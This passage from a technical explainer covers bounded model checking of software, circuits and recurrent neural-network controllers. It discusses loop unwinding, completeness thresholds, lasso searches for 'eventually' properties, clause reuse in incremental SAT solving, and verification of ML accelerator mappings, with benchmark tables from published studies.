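Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda extended BMC to software with CBMC, a checker for C programs. According to JKU's *Bounded Model Checking*, a web page by one of the method's inventors, their work shared the 2018 CAV Award, a prize for computer-aided verification, with the original work on hardware.

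A software checker has to find the copies itself, because a program can contain loops anywhere. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of nested "if" statements. A recurrent network that reads n inputs could have this loop, where step computes one copy of the cell:

```
i = 0;
while (i < n) { h = step(h, x[i]); i = i + 1; }
```

After three unwindings it becomes

```
i = 0;
if (i < n) { h = step(h, x[i]); i = i + 1;
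  if (i < n) { h = step(h, x[i]); i = i + 1;
    if (i < n) { h = step(h, x[i]); i = i + 1;
      assert(!(i < n));
    }
  }
}
```

The last statement, the unwinding assertion, fails if some run would enter the loop a fourth time. The solver checks it together with the program's other properties, and if it can never fail, the three copies cover every run. The checker can also replace the assertion with an assumption that the loop has ended. The solver then ignores longer runs, so an UNSAT answer covers only runs with at most three iterations.

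If n is always 3, the assertion holds and the bounded check is complete. Similarly, the LSTMs that read an MNIST digit in seven pieces never take an eighth step, so a proof for seven steps covers every step they take. The same applies to a classifier for sentences of at most 50 words, provided the query covers every length up to 50.

A controller runs in a loop that begins "while (true)", so the unwinding assertion fails no matter how many copies of the loop body are made. A proof that the pendulum stays within its limits for seven steps therefore does not cover the eighth, and some of the pendulum properties did fail at a later step.

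Hardware can also have a natural last step. *Bounded Model Checking*, a 2003 survey by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, describes a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by repeated shifting and adding. A bound of k = i + 1 is enough to verify output bit i, counting from 0. Their solver took less than a second for bit 0 and 183 seconds for bit 15, and each answer was a full proof for that bit.

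### Completeness thresholds

For a system that never stops, a bounded proof becomes a full proof if k is large enough to cover everything the system can do. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) defines a completeness threshold as a number such that the property holds for runs of any length if no counterexample of that length or shorter exists.

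Every finite circuit has a depth beyond which bounded model checking need not search for violations of a safety property. A circuit with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. As in Alsmann and Lange's argument for finite-precision models, removing the steps between two visits to the same state leaves a shorter valid run. The shortest counterexample therefore visits no state twice, so it has at most 2^n − 1 steps.

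This limit is usually too large to use. For example, a 32-bit counter can take 4,294,967,295 steps to reach its last state. Clarke and colleagues point out that the limit can be exponential in the number of state bits and that solving time can be exponential in the size of the unrolled formula, so the procedure is doubly exponential in the worst case.

A smaller threshold for safety properties is the number of steps, d, within which the system can reach every reachable state. For the repaired two-bit counter, d is 2. To confirm d, a solver has to show that every state reachable in d + 1 steps is also reachable in d or fewer. This statement has the form "for every run there is another run", which is harder to check than an ordinary SAT query.

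A SAT solver can more easily find the length of the longest run that visits no state twice. The query contains k copies of T and requires all k + 1 states to differ. If the query is UNSAT, every run of k steps repeats a state, so k is a valid threshold. For k = 100, this takes 5,050 pairwise comparisons of states. Clarke and colleagues give an encoding that grows in proportion to k log k instead of k².

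The longest run without repetition can greatly overestimate the number of steps needed. If every state leads directly to every other, one step is enough to reach any state, but a run without repetition can visit them all. This estimate works well for other circuits. In 1999, Biere and colleagues checked a circuit that rotates the contents of its registers by one position per step. Ten four-bit registers have 2^40 possible contents, but the longest run without repetition had only ten steps. The solver PROVE confirmed this in one second and verified the property in another 55 seconds.

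Some industrial circuits also have small thresholds. According to the 2003 survey, other researchers analyzed circuit structure and found thresholds as small as 20 for many designs.

### Real-valued and quantized states

The counting argument fails for a hidden state made of real numbers, because a run can visit new states forever. For example, suppose the cell h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1}/2 + x_t) has inputs between −3 and 3 and an initial state of 0. The largest possible state after t steps is 6(1 − 2^(−t)), which approaches 6 but never reaches it. The second column of the table shows these values, and the third shows the values when the cell rounds every new state down to a multiple of 0.25.

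| Step t | Largest state, real numbers | Largest state, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.8125 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 5.90625 | 5.75 |

With real numbers, the state can first reach 5.9 at step 6 and 5.999 at step 13. The horizon needed to find a violation depends on how close the limit is to 6, so no single horizon works for every limit.

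No algorithm can compute a completeness threshold for every ReLU network and property. If one could, solving the unrolled query at that threshold would decide the unbounded problem, which Bollig proved undecidable. Particular networks can still have usable thresholds. For example, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti found one for a cart-pole controller when a further step added no new reachable states.

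The rounded cell has only 24 reachable states, the multiples of 0.25 from 0 to 5.75, and it can reach all of them within five steps. An UNSAT answer at horizon 5 therefore proves the property for every horizon. Quantized networks, which store each value in a small fixed number of bits, regain completeness thresholds in this way. The general limit is still as impractical as Alsmann and Lange's, but the set of reachable states may stop growing much sooner, as it does here.

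A query that uses this argument must model the rounding exactly. With real numbers the cell can reach 5.8 at step 5, but the rounded cell never does, and under a different rounding rule a quantized state could exceed the real-valued one. The solver therefore needs either integer variables for the rounding or a bit-by-bit description of the arithmetic.

### Searching for a repeating path

A run that reaches a bad state refutes a safety property, but no finite run by itself refutes a property such as "the pendulum eventually stands upright", because the pendulum might reach the goal one step later. A counterexample to an "eventually" property is an infinite run. A finite formula can describe an infinite run if the run is a lasso, which is a path that leads to some state and then loops back to it forever.

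Biere and colleagues illustrate this in their 1999 paper with a three-bit shift register. At each step the bits move one place and a new bit enters. The new bit should be 0, so that the register is empty after three steps, but a design error makes it 1. The formula contains two copies of T, a condition that no state on the path is 000, and a condition that the last state can move back to a state on the path. The solver finds the state 111, which moves to itself, so the register can stay full forever.

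Hosseini and colleagues apply the same idea to recurrent controllers. They look for a run that returns to an earlier environment state and hidden state without ever reaching the goal. Both have to match because the same environment state with a different hidden state could lead to a different action.

The closed loop of accumulator and environment described earlier contains such a lasso. Starting from 3, the loop reaches an environment state of −3.1875 and a hidden state of 0 at step 5. The next step changes neither value, so they stay the same forever. This run refutes the property "the environment state eventually falls to −4 or below".

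The published pseudocode checks a weaker condition. For each step, it computes the set of pairs of environment and hidden states that runs can reach without meeting the goal. It reports a violation as soon as this set overlaps the set for an earlier step. But two runs can pass through the same pair at different times without either repeating it. Suppose the environment state starts between 2 and 4 and falls by 1 at every step, the hidden state is always 0, and the goal is to reach 0 or below. After one step the environment state lies between 1 and 3, which overlaps the starting range, so the algorithm would report a violation even though every run reaches the goal within four steps.

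The paper's proof infers from an overlap between two sets that a single run repeats, which does not follow when several starting states are possible. The pendulum experiment starts from an uncertain position, so its refutations are reliable only if the program imposes the stricter condition that a single run repeats. The unrolled query can do this by requiring the pair at step t to equal the pair at an earlier step of the same run. In the falling example, this requires s_1 = s_0 and s_1 = s_0 − 1, so the query is UNSAT.

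Hosseini and colleagues note that the search needs exact sets. Bound propagation can make two sets appear to overlap when they do not, which would produce false violations. A search to depth 20 compares up to 210 pairs of steps.

Lassos are also rarer when states are real numbers. If a state starts at 1 and halves at every step, it never reaches 0, so the property "the state eventually equals 0" is false. But the state never repeats, so a lasso search would continue without an answer. ReLU cells produce exact repetitions more easily than smooth cells because a ReLU can hold a value at exactly 0.

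A lasso search can refute an "eventually" property but never prove it. An ordinary bounded query can prove it by showing that every run reaches the goal within k steps. This proof is complete even if the system keeps running after step k, since later steps cannot change whether the goal was reached. For finite systems, the 2003 survey shows that one of the two searches must succeed at some k. The halving example shows that both can continue forever without succeeding when the state is a real number.

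### How deep the searches reached

Before BMC, the standard tools for checking large circuits used binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a whole set of states as a graph. These tools can run out of memory, but they can prove that a property holds for executions of any length. In their 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues collected comparisons of BMC and BDD-based tools from three companies.

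| Company | Test cases | Depths k | Solved with SAT | Longest solved case (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13 hardware designs with known bugs | 5 to 38 | 13 | 381 |
| Intel | 17 circuits | 5 to 60 | 14 | 1,070 |
| Compaq | 8 cases from the memory system of a microprocessor | 25 to 144 | 8 | 10,820 |

According to the survey, BMC was usually faster than BDDs at finding bugs, but its advantage shrank with depth. With typical designs and the solvers of that time, it usually could not reach bugs beyond 80 cycles in a reasonable time. The Compaq case at depth 144 was an exception.

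Depth alone was a poor predictor of solving time. Intel's solver took 1,070 seconds for a circuit at depth 12 but only 40 seconds for another at depth 28. Compaq's took 586 seconds at depth 34 and 39 seconds at depth 38. The three circuits that Intel's solver could not solve had depths of 40, 41 and 60.

These depths exceed the 10 to 20 steps that exact solvers reached for recurrent controllers, but the comparison favours hardware. The IBM cases all contained bugs, whereas most of the long runs for recurrent networks were proofs. Circuits also have Boolean states, so a SAT solver can check them without solving a linear programme for each combination of cases.

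An experiment in the 1999 paper shows the difference between the two kinds of answer. The circuit lets several users access a shared resource one at a time, and the property is that every request eventually succeeds. The table shows the times in seconds for 15 users.

| Solver | No counterexample, k = 5 | No counterexample, k = 10 | Counterexample in a faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATO | 1 | 168 | 0 |
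| PROVE | 27 | 1,992 | 1 |

For PROVE, the five additional steps multiplied the time by 74, a factor of about 2.4 per step. This is within the range of 1.5 to 4.3 measured for the lunar lander, although the two queries differ and this one also contains conditions for loops, whose number grows with k. Still, much as with the pendulum controller, proofs become much slower with depth, while a shallow counterexample takes almost no time.

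The industrial results are weaker evidence that most bugs occur at small k, because IBM chose designs with known bugs. A bug too deep for any available tool to find would not have been in the collection. For a recurrent network, the depth of a violation depends on how quickly its state can change. The accumulator needs six steps to reach 16 but 100 steps to reach 300.

### Reusing what the solver has learned

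BMC users normally raise k one step at a time. The formula for k + 1 keeps the initial condition and the first k copies of T and adds one more copy, so solving it from scratch repeats most of the work. Een and Sörensson (2003), in *Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving*, showed that a very small change to a standard SAT solver lets it solve such a series of formulas efficiently.

The savings come from reusing learned clauses, the rules that a solver records when a set of choices leads to a conflict. A clause stays valid at the next k if its derivation used only constraints that are still in the formula. The initial condition and the old copies of T remain, but the old violation condition does not. If the solver derived a clause using "bad at step 5", it cannot reuse that clause when it looks for a violation at step 6.

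*Pruning techniques for the bounded model checking problem* (Strichman, 2001) proposed using constraints learned at one bound to speed up the next. It also described a second kind of reuse, called constraints replication, which copies learned clauses from some time steps to others within a single formula. If a clause follows from the copies of T for steps 3 and 4 alone, the same clause with its step numbers shifted by 4 must hold for steps 7 and 8.

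The same reasoning applies to ReLU cells. Take the cell h_t = ReLU(x_t − 2h_{t-1}) with inputs between 1 and 2 and h_0 = 0. If the state is 0 at step 3, the pre-activation at step 4 is x_4, which is at least 1. The neuron therefore cannot be in its zero case at both steps. The derivation uses only the cell and the input range, so the rule holds for every pair of neighbouring steps. A solver that derives the rule once can add it for all nine pairs in a ten-step query, which reduces the number of possible case combinations from 1,024 to at most 144.

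Some facts that a solver derives at one time step do not hold at others. For example, the neuron is always positive at step 1 because the initial state is 0, but it can be zero at step 2, as when x_1 = 1.5 and x_2 = 1. Facts that depend on h_0 therefore hold only at their own step. So do facts derived from big-M bounds that differ by step, because those bounds already contain information about the initial state. In robustness queries the input ranges also differ by step, so a solver has to derive a fact again or prove it for a range that contains them all.

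Published results on tuned solvers show large gains but do not isolate the effect of reuse. IBM's tests compared the standard SAT solver GRASP with a version adapted to BMC, which had both shared clauses and new rules for choosing variables. The table gives times in seconds for six of the 13 designs, and the last column shows CHAFF, a newer solver with no special tuning.

| Depth k | GRASP | GRASP, tuned for BMC | CHAFF |
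|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 2 | under 1 |
| 14 | no result | no result | 9.8 |
| 24 | 510 | 12 | 3.7 |
| 31 | no result | 312 | 380.5 |
| 35 | 6,317 | 20 | 85 |
| 38 | 9,035 | 25 | 131.6 |

Tuning made GRASP more than 300 times as fast at depths 35 and 38, and faster than CHAFF. But CHAFF solved all 13 designs and the tuned GRASP solved only ten, so general progress in solvers mattered at least as much as knowledge of the repeated structure. Copying too many clauses also slows the solver down, which led many BMC tools to abandon replication.

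Verifiers for recurrent networks have made little use of either technique. The exact algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues passes each query to the MILP solver as one problem, and its bound propagation carries forward ranges but not the conflicts the solver finds during search. Equality declarations in VNN-LIB 2.0 do give a solver the information it needs to copy rules between networks. RnnVerify's invariants come closest to this kind of reuse, since each one holds at every step.

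### Neural controllers and accelerator code

For a feed-forward controller, the BMC formula contains only the environment's state, because the controller has no memory. Each copy of T consists of the controller network and the environment's response. In their 2021 study of such controllers, Akintunde and colleagues explicitly aimed to find shallow bugs (failures within a few steps of the start) and cited experience with BMC as a reason to expect such bugs. They describe their method as technically different from BMC but having a similar advantage over full exploration when only part of the system needs checking.

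The parallel algorithm gives different paths to different solver processes instead of putting the whole tree of possible runs into one query. For a safety property, it can stop as soon as one process finds a violation, so it helps more with finding bugs than with proofs.

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested BMC on the hardware that runs neural networks. The aim was to prove that an accelerator chip computes the same result as the program code it replaces. For example, a compiler may replace the code for a network layer with a single command to the chip, and that command can start dozens of loops inside the hardware.

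BMC with the SMT solver Z3 failed on even the smallest cases because it had to unroll nested loops, which multiplies the number of copies. Unrolling four nested loops of 16 iterations each produces 65,536 copies of the innermost statement, whereas unrolling a single loop over 16 time steps produces 16 copies of the cell. The failure is therefore weak evidence about unrolling over time alone. It is more relevant to running a software checker on a recurrent network's source code, where the loop over time steps contains a loop over neurons, which in turn contains a loop over weights. Eight steps of the pendulum controller, with 16 hidden units and 18 weights per unit, would require 2,304 copies of the innermost multiplication, whereas a MILP encoder writes the same computation as 128 equations.

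Checking the source code with a tool that models the program's arithmetic bit by bit also covers rounding, overflow and programming errors, which a MILP over real numbers leaves out.

Gaonkar and colleagues' own tool, Bolt, matches the loops in the program with those in the hardware and uses invariants to avoid unrolling them. It verified the smallest case, a pooling operation with four loops, in one second. A linear layer with 29 loops took 423 seconds at a reduced size and 18,351 seconds (about five hours) at a larger one. At the size of the real chip, Bolt produced no result within six hours.

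By default, Bolt uses invariants for loops that the program and the hardware share, but it still unrolls loops that exist on only one side. Replacing this unrolling with additional invariants cut the time for the linear layer by up to 52%, but other cases took about as long as before or longer.
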